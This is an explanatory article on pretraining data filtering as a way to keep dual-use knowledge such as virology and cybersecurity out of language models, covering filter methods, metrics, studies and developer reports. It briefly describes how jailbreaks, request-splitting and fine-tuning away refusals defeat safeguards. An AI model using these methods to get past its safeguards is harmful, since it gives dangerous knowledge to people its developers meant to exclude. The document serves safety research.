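# Training many separately filtered models at the cost of one

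## Dual-use knowledge, data filtering and the demand for several models

Data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject from a language model's training data. Developers use it to keep out dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology or computer security. The resulting model lacks that knowledge for every user. A developer who wants one version with virology and another without it has to train two models. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the cost of this prohibitive for the largest systems. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several differently filtered models, or close approximations of them, from one training run.

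### How a language model acquires knowledge

A large language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the long first phase, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model on an enormous body of text. The loss measures how bad each prediction was, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. After each batch of text, a gradient update shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a pretrained model with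 a smaller, more specific set of text. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, but anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune them for other purposes.

Most current language models are Transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then processes each token separately through a wide row of artificial neurons. In ordinary training, a batch of virology papers updates the weights in all of these blocks, so knowledge of viruses spreads through the network and mixes with knowledge of grammar and school chemistry.

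### What refusals and classifiers leave behind

The usual protections come after pretraining. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, which makes it more likely to refuse similar requests. This training doesn't penalise the model for retaining the dangerous knowledge. An output classifier is a separate system that screens requests and answers, so it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier used this way. When it detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities.

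An attacker can try to get past these layers with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the safeguards. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Some defences have since become much harder to beat. Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its own and outside testing of that model's cybersecurity safeguards found no jailbreak of critical severity. However, those tests measured the safeguards, and the model still contains the knowledge they protect.

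Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download the weights, run the model without the classifier and fine-tune away its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering in open-weight models, reports that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undid existing tamper-resistant methods. It quotes Jain and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, so a little more fine-tuning revives them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, survey the literature on post-hoc unlearning, which changes a finished model to suppress knowledge it has already learned. They conclude that current unlearning methods also fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

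Filtering works differently because the model never trains on the sensitive text, so an attacker has to teach it the subject rather than uncover hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights without text on dual-use biology, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Filtering makes the knowledge harder to recover, though not impossible, and how much harder depends on the kind of model. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested filtering on open-weight protein models, which train mainly on biological data. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the Institute judged filtering effective and selective for these models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

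### Same question, different asker

One filtered model is not enough, because virology knowledge has beneficial uses as well as dangerous ones. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, as Anthropic notes in explaining why its classifiers struggle to separate good uses from bad. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the simpler example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether an answer is safe depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the wording of the question.

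In this dual-use dilemma, a system that judges requests by content alone will refuse some legitimate researchers and help some people it should not. Wybitul adds that attackers can easily exploit the second kind of error by breaking a plainly harmful request into innocuous ones and assembling the answers. He proposes access control, in which users prove who they are through identity checks or biosafety certificates and receive only the categories of knowledge that their credentials cover.

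Developers already sort their users this way. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1's successor, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also available to vetted life scientists and cyberdefenders. OpenAI has an access tier for vetted users of its mainline models, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine development among the uses it may approve. OpenAI also has a separate model for biologists, which it presented in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and has offered to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026.

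Vetting people by profession alone is not enough. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development.

When one model is offered with two sets of safeguards, a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous member of the public use the same weights, so an anonymous user who gets past the classifiers has access to the same virology knowledge as the laboratory. Tightening the classifiers makes this harder but also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August 2026 cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%, but the company conceded that the model was still not usable for professional biology research and drug development.

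A more robust arrangement would give the two users different models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls these Model[with-X] and Model[no-X], where X is some dual-use capability. Users who pass a review get access to the first through a separate, secured channel, and everyone else gets the second. If the developer makes Model[no-X] by filtering its training data, the model lacks the knowledge that a jailbreak would try to unlock. Wybitul accepts that this makes separately trained models robust, but considers them impractical because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens.

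### Four domains, sixteen profiles

Core data is the general text that every version of the model is trained on. An auxiliary domain is a sensitive subject whose data is labeled so that the developer can withhold or confine it. A capability profile is the set of auxiliary domains whose knowledge a given version is allowed to contain. Each combination of domains is a different profile, so the number of possible models grows quickly as domains are added.

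*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used four auxiliary domains in its main experiments: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. The anonymous user's profile is empty, so they get a model with core data only. The vaccine laboratory's profile contains virology. A firm that defends power stations might need both cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

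Each of the four domains is either in a profile or out of it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible profiles. With filtering, each profile needs its own training run on its own selection of text (for the profile that keeps all four domains, that is the unfiltered run). A fifth domain would bring the number to 32, and ten would bring it to 1,024. A developer may not want every combination. Roland and colleagues mostly compared five profiles, the one that keeps no domain and the four that keep a single domain, but even those need five training runs with filtering.

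Most of that training is repetition. In the same experiments, the core data came to 16 billion tokens and each auxiliary domain to roughly 40 million, so the four domains together were about 1% of the size of the core. Sixteen filtered runs would each process the same 16 billion core tokens and differ only in the auxiliary data.

### The compute ratio

To tell whether a method that uses less compute imitates filtering, researchers need to measure how much a model has learned about each domain. The natural starting point is the loss on held-out text from that domain, but it is hard to judge whether a difference in loss is large or small. For example, an average loss of 2.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9.1% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8.2%.

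Roland and colleagues answer by converting loss into training time. They take a baseline, an ordinary model trained on everything, and record its loss on each domain throughout training. For any other model they then ask how far into its training the baseline had reached the same loss. The compute ratio is that point as a fraction of the baseline's whole run:

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D_i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}}, D_i)\big)}$$

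Here $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the final loss of model $M$ on domain $D_i$, $M_{\mathrm{BL}}$ is the baseline, and $L_i(s)$ is a smooth curve fitted to the baseline's loss on that domain after $s$ training steps. The inverse, $L_i^{-1}$, maps a loss to the step at which the baseline reached it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline's loss on virology text follows

$$L(s) = 2 + 4\,s^{-0.25}$$

over a run of 10,000 steps. Since $10{,}000^{-0.25}$ is 0.1, the baseline finishes at a loss of 2.4. A second model, trained by some other method, finishes at 2.5. To find the matching step, solve $4\,s^{-0.25} = 0.5$, which gives $s^{0.25} = 8$ and $s = 4{,}096$. The compute ratio is 4,096 / 10,000, or about 0.41: the second model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 41% of the way through its training.

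A gap of 0.1 in loss therefore corresponds to well over half of the training run here, though early in the run it would have corresponded to very little of it. On the same curve, the baseline takes only about 134 steps to get from a loss of 3.0 to 2.9, but 5,904 steps to get from 2.5 to 2.4. Later improvements take more steps, and how many more depends on the text and the size of the model. Measuring gaps in training steps allows comparisons between virology papers and Lisp code, or between a small model and a large one.

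A ratio of 1 means a model matches the finished baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it does better. The curve that Roland and colleagues fit has no constant term like the 2 in the example, so any loss below the baseline's final value still converts to a definite number of steps. A ratio of 0 would mean complete removal, with the model no better at predicting the domain's text than the baseline was before training. Even a perfectly filtered model scores above 0, because the grammar and ordinary vocabulary it learns from core data also help it predict a virology paper. The fair target for a method that uses less compute is therefore the ratio that real filtering achieves on the removed domain.

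This gives three averages. Core performance is the compute ratio on general text, retain performance is the mean ratio over the auxiliary domains that a profile keeps, and forget performance is the mean ratio over the domains it removes. Higher is better for core and retain performance, and lower is better for forget performance.

The ratio is relative to a baseline of the same size, so it can mislead when large models are compared with small ones. In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Roland and colleagues caution that bigger models remain better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to lack, even where their compute ratios are lower. The ratios are also not directly comparable with every similar figure. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text for their largest filtered models, which looks like a ratio of about 0.00014. However, they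 obtained it from a curve through fully trained unfiltered models of different sizes, whereas the compute ratio follows a single model size through training.

The aim is to give every profile a model with core and retain performance near 1 and forget performance as low as filtering achieves, using the training compute of one baseline run for all of them. The lower-compute methods that attempt this either use branching or confine each auxiliary domain to removable weights.

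## How filters choose text, and what they cost in neighbouring knowledge

A pretraining filter uses a scoring rule to estimate how likely a piece of text is to belong to the unwanted subject, and removes text that scores above a threshold. Some text on the subject will score too low and stay in the training data, and some harmless text will score too high and be removed. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that was unwanted. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Harmless text on neighbouring subjects is most at risk because it shares so much vocabulary with the target. For example, a filter for bioweapons knowledge is more likely to remove an immunology paper than a recipe.

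### A blocklist, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describe their filter step by step. It targets the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and bioterrorism. Experts wrote the questions as proxies, so the answers are harmless in themselves but overlap with what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon.

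The benchmark also comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain this proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if the proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers. This gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A random sample includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

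A plain text search, which needs no AI model, finds the documents with fewer than two of these terms, and they go straight into the training data. These made up 91.58% of the web documents. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, which reads each document in chunks and estimates the probability that it contains proxy knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were journal papers, so the classifier might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture transcript. To prevent this, they had a language model rewrite many of the examples as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled.

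The filter discards a document if the classifier gives any chunk of it more than about a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge (a threshold of 0.0105). In the final phase of training, this removed 4.96% of documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% once the test included web pages. Precision on the real training data was probably much lower, because proxy knowledge made up over a third of the test documents and is far rarer on the web. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of web documents, so if 1% of web documents contained proxy knowledge, at most 12% of the flagged ones could contain it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data, because that would have required labelling a great deal of text, but they accept that their filters probably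 have high false-positive rates. Their random samples of removed documents include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an article about a basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering.

Running both stages of the procedure on all the data took only 0.83% as much compute as training one model, and about half of that went on generating the rewritten documents for the classifier. Running the classifier only on the final phase of training lowered the total to 0.61%.

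### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stage with a richer mix, in which half the tokens came from the web and the rest from academic text and worked instructions.

The "strong filter" used only the blocklist in both phases, removing every document with two or more blocked terms. The "weak filter" did the same in the first phase, but in the annealing phase it kept any of these documents that passed the classifier. The researchers also trained models with the two remaining combinations.

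The researchers scored WMDP-Bio in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes all four options, and they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze version, the prompt includes only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The general average covers MMLU, which tests 57 school and professional subjects, and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading (PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag).

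| Filter in main phase / annealing phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / blocklist and classifier (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier / blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |
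| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

Every filter brought the model close to chance on the cloze questions, but the filtered models stayed about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it.

The weak filter's higher general average is not good evidence that filtering helps. Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. The unfiltered model scored 51.9% on LAMBADA in a separate evaluation in the same paper, so differences of a few points on that test probably mean little.

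O'Brien and colleagues plotted a separate score for benign biology, based on the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU, but did not print the numbers. They report no apparent net degradation of "non-bio capabilities", which does not rule out some loss in biology.

### Filling the gap with ordinary biology

All of these models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones needed other text to replace what was removed. The replacement text affects both how much they learn and how to interpret their scores.

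The annealing mix contained about 89 million documents, of which 31 million came from a collection of scientific papers. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the mix, about 8.3 million documents, and most of those came from that collection. If a developer fills such a gap with general web text, the model trains on noticeably less science and loses benign expertise for no safety benefit. It will then do worse on WMDP-Bio partly because it lacks the targeted knowledge and partly because it is weaker at science in general, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

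For the weak filter, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that contained two or more blocked terms but that the classifier had approved. These are largely ordinary texts about biology and medicine, so the share of science in the mix stayed about the same. This makes the drop in the WMDP-Bio score better evidence that the model lacks the specific knowledge. The replacement text may also explain why the MMLU score was higher than under the strong filter. However, the weak filter also removed only about half as many annealing documents, and the experiment did not vary the replacement text and the number of documents removed separately.

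### Why a fall of 2.9 points counts as a third

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data, which they drew from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure.

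That is a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original accuracy. Chen and colleagues call it a 33% relative reduction because they count only the accuracy above chance, which is 25% on four-option questions:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model lost 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Suppose each model has learned some of the answers and guesses the rest, and a quarter of its guesses are right. The unfiltered model's accuracy of 33.7% then corresponds to having learned 11.6% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% to having learned 7.7%, which is about a third fewer.

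However, the calculated reduction becomes unstable when the unfiltered model's accuracy is close to chance. If the two accuracies were each off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be anything from 25% to 41%. The same calculation on O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter gives a reduction of 50% on the multiple-choice questions and 84% on the cloze questions. The models and question sets differ too much to rank the two filters by these figures, but the figures show how much the answer format can change the result even for one model.

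Chen and colleagues could trade safety against usefulness by moving the threshold. When they filtered too aggressively, performance dropped most on natural science, the benign chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, they found no significant drop in natural science, general MMLU, mathematics, code or prose.

Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They compared candidates by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, at most 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they filtered the training data with a two-step combination of the two, the model trained on it knew slightly more about weapons, not less. They suspect that the test documents, which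 were synthetic, differed too much from real pretraining documents. In the end they used the small classifier alone.

### Filtering single tokens

All of these filters keep or discard whole documents, but a single document often mixes subjects. In a collection of educational web pages, Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% contained no medical tokens. Their document-level classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. A document filter therefore leaves many scattered medical sentences in the training data and discards a lot of text about other subjects. They propose filtering individual tokens instead.

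The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous domain because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show measurable ability in dangerous tasks. Testing them on such tasks could not have revealed whether filtering had worked. Medicine is a large body of knowledge that small models can partly learn, and it has a close neighbour, biology, that the filter should leave alone. The researchers drew the boundary at clinical usefulness, counting virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical genetics.

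Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford obtained labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The procedure was as follows:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B, had a language model describe each feature, and kept about 600 features whose descriptions were medical.
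2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. As a result, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, and not only the last word.

Labelling an entire pretraining corpus this way would take far too much compute. The researchers instead labelled a sample and used it to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. It is built on a pair of small language models that read the text in opposite directions, because the words on both sides of a term like "virus" help show whether it belongs to medicine or to computer security. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

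Filters can use the labels in two ways. Take the sentence "The museum's founder died of tuberculosis in 1911", with "tuberculosis" labelled as medical. Loss masking keeps the word in the model's input but leaves the model's prediction of that word out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it there. Removal replaces the word with a placeholder, so the word never reaches the model. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model can still learn something about tuberculosis by using the word to predict what follows. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

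To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers. Token filtering's advantage on medicine grew with model size. The 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text came from removing tokens in the largest models. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold, so an unfiltered model could reach the same medical loss with about a thirtieth of the compute.

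These ratios make token filtering look somewhat more effective than it is, because they measure how well a model predicts medical words, and token filtering removes training on exactly that task. Question answering is a fairer test. All the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When another language model graded free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct far less often than the unfiltered one (the paper gives the drop as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another), and document filtering had a milder effect. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

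### The price in biology

Rathi and Radford saw a slight reduction in biology performance and no noticeable damage on subjects outside medicine and biology. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found greater damage to biology in a separate comparison in *DETER*, a study mainly about suppressing knowledge during pretraining. They trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights and measured the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which detects changes too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

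At 521 million weights, document filtering raised the loss by 1.37 on medical answers and 0.40 on biology answers. Token removal raised it by 2.61 and 0.72, nearly twice as much in each case. At all four model sizes, the ratio of the medical increase to the biology increase was almost the same for the two methods. Both had little effect on general text.

This result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding, since Glarou and Jaggi tested only one setting of each filter at each size. A document filter strict enough to match token filtering's effect on medicine might have removed more knowledge of biology. But the result suggests that a developer who switches from a typical document filter to a token filter should expect to lose more of the neighbouring subject along with the target.

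### Refusing questions about a subject the model never learned

A model that has read nothing about a subject might not recognise it, which would make it hard for developers to train the model to refuse questions on that subject. Similarly, in earlier work on toxic language, models that had read less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests.

Rathi and Radford tested the same concern in medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking was slightly worse than the unfiltered one at refusing health questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

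Their explanation is that refusing medical questions only requires a model to separate words it has learned to predict from words it has not. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model can't identify it this way. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

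Rathi and Radford found that small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. This limits the shortcut's use for access control, because a developer who removes both subjects may be unable to train the model to handle them differently.

### Missed text and wasted text

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes at this scale. Rathi and Radford's best one disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on 11% of tokens. They also flipped some of its labels at random to imitate a worse classifier. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect.

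They also found a partial remedy, which is to set the threshold so low that the filter removes almost all medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. The remaining text still contains examples of the harmless subjects, and a large enough model can learn them from fewer examples. At any given size, however, the stricter filters made models worse at everything, so removing more of the medical text this way takes more compute to maintain performance on the harmless subjects.

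The harm done by text that a filter misses is hard to isolate. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights trained on data filtered to exclude the programming language Rust. The filter missed about 259,000 Rust tokens. The model's Rust code compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. The remaining ability may come partly from the missed text and partly from other programming languages, which a Rust filter would not remove.

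O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist removed around 10% of the training data with little effect on most benchmarks, which led them to see under-filtering as a more common concern than over-filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some capabilities, but lists filtering errors and harm to the quality of the dataset among its difficulties. It also says filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. In some fields, no threshold will cleanly separate the text to remove from the text to keep. Offensive hacking and defensive security, for example, draw on much of the same material, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether filters can separate such intertwined capabilities as unresolved.

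### What multiple-choice tests miss

The evidence for strict filtering comes from benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can score well on those without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the full WMDP-Bio test right. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other language models all answered 405 of the questions, nearly a third, correctly from the answer choices alone. The weakly filtered model still scored 56.8% on those questions, compared with 33.9% on the rest.

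They removed these questions from their measure of dangerous knowledge but ran the general benchmarks in their standard form. If those benchmarks allow similar shortcuts, a filtered model could lose some knowledge of biology without its biology score falling. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this concern, since their finer measure showed a loss in biology at every size, even with document filtering.

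The questions also don't test the expertise most at risk from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' biology score covers high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlap so much with WMDP-Bio, which was sensible for separating harmless from targeted knowledge. But vaccine developers and clinical geneticists work in that overlap, and a model could pass a college biology exam while being of little use to them.

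Averages can also hide uneven effects. The clearest example is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. In their largest model, the correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 on average across 31 viral tests, but by 0.342 for the retrovirus family and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Someone who saw only the average would have overestimated the protection against influenza. Performance on non-viral proteins stayed almost unchanged on average, but that could also conceal a loss in one part of this broad group.

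O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially harm abilities in another. A direct test would have specialists in the neighbouring fields use filtered and unfiltered models for their own work. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford did not run such a test.

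## What developers of large models report about filtering

Most research on filtering has used small models. Developers of far larger commercial models disclose much less about it, and what they disclose is less encouraging.

### Anthropic's decision against filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not adopted pretraining filters against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that jailbreaks and stolen weights would matter less if a model lacked the knowledge. But when Anthropic removed only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, the models' abilities in the area fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results, but probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models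 much less useful for science. He was not sure the lower risk would justify this loss. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

Wei preferred Anthropic's classifiers because the company can update them when a new jailbreak or threat appears, whereas changing a pretraining filter means retraining the model. He limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that filtering might still make sense for subjects with few beneficial uses, or for papers about controlling AI systems, which a misaligned model could exploit.

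Wei gave no figures. The closest published figures come from Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, whose filter cut a medium-sized model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons by a third. They took this as evidence that harmful and harmless data can be separated. But two thirds of the measured knowledge remained, so the result would also fit Wei's description of a small effect. Wei did not say whether he had this experiment in mind.

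### Did Anthropic filter Claude Opus 4?

One reply to Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already removed some weapons-related text from the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, supposedly to keep the model below AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic requires stronger protections at ASL-3. For weapons, a model reaches that level if it can give significant help to people who have only basic technical training.

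According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. The document's table of deployment measures includes classifiers, monitoring, a bug bounty and vetted access, but no data filter. The safeguards plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) doesn't include one either. The system card for the Claude 4 models describes data cleaning in general terms, as deduplication and classification. Classification could include a weapons filter, but none of these passages confirms that Anthropic used one.

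The system card reports test results relevant to what such a filter could achieve. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, with only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average. The group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable, but judged this result too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53.

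Help with planning rose sharply from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, but measured knowledge of biological weapons stayed about the same. Sonnet 3.7 answered 18 of 33 questions on the subject better than experts did, and Opus 4 answered 17. Anthropic warns that the human grading of these questions was unreliable. The models also had search tools in the knowledge tests, so the scores don't measure only what the weights contained.

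A filter on weapons text could produce this pattern, but so could better reasoning and tool use in a model with no such filter. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4 with a version trained on differently filtered data.

### O'Brien's questions about method

Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account was useful but left out too much to count strongly against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how much related knowledge the models lost for a given drop in dangerous ability, and whether anyone had tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning on safe data. He also asked about the filter, the replacement text and the tests. Chen and colleagues' experiment answers some of these questions, although it may not be the work Wei described.

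O'Brien wanted to know whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a procedure with several stages. A weak filter can have a small effect because it misses much of the dangerous text. Chen and colleagues tried six classification methods and found the weapons information they were looking for when they read samples of the flagged text. This is evidence of good precision but not of good recall, which they measured only on synthetic documents. The small effect they found could mean that the dangerous ability comes mostly from ordinary science, or that the filter missed much of the weapons text.

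Wei's other claim, that broad filtering would remove too much useful science, depends partly on what replaces the filtered text. Chen and colleagues did not describe replacing the filtered biology text with other biology text. O'Brien reported that in his project, extra general biology text prevented most of the loss of benign knowledge, although the published comparison doesn't isolate that effect. If Anthropic did not try this, the loss might be smaller than Wei expected. However, replacement text can't preserve a useful subject, such as virology, if the filter has to remove that subject itself.

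The choice of tests may account for much of the disagreement. O'Brien distinguished textbook-like questions from agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a long, multi-step task, and asked which kind Anthropic had used. Chen and colleagues' evidence on weapons knowledge comes from multiple-choice questions, as does most of O'Brien's. O'Brien acknowledged the limitations of such questions. A filter could lower a model's score on them to near chance and still leave most of its ability to help someone plan and troubleshoot a long project. In that case, O'Brien's results and Wei's account could both be accurate.

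Differences in scale might also explain it. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how the effect of filtering changes with model size but lacked the compute. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he calls filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

### OpenAI's reused filter

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to the model card released with the model, quoted in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and GPT-4o was an earlier, closed model.

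So at least one large developer considered a filter of this kind compatible with a general-purpose commercial model. This is weak evidence against the view that filtering always makes a model much less useful. It would help to know how much text the filter removed, because a very narrow filter would do the model little harm but might also achieve little.

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that companies keep such details private because of competition and copyright concerns. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a developer filters at all.

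### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published a comparison of a very large model with and without data removal. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly three trillion weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

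Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For the open release, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

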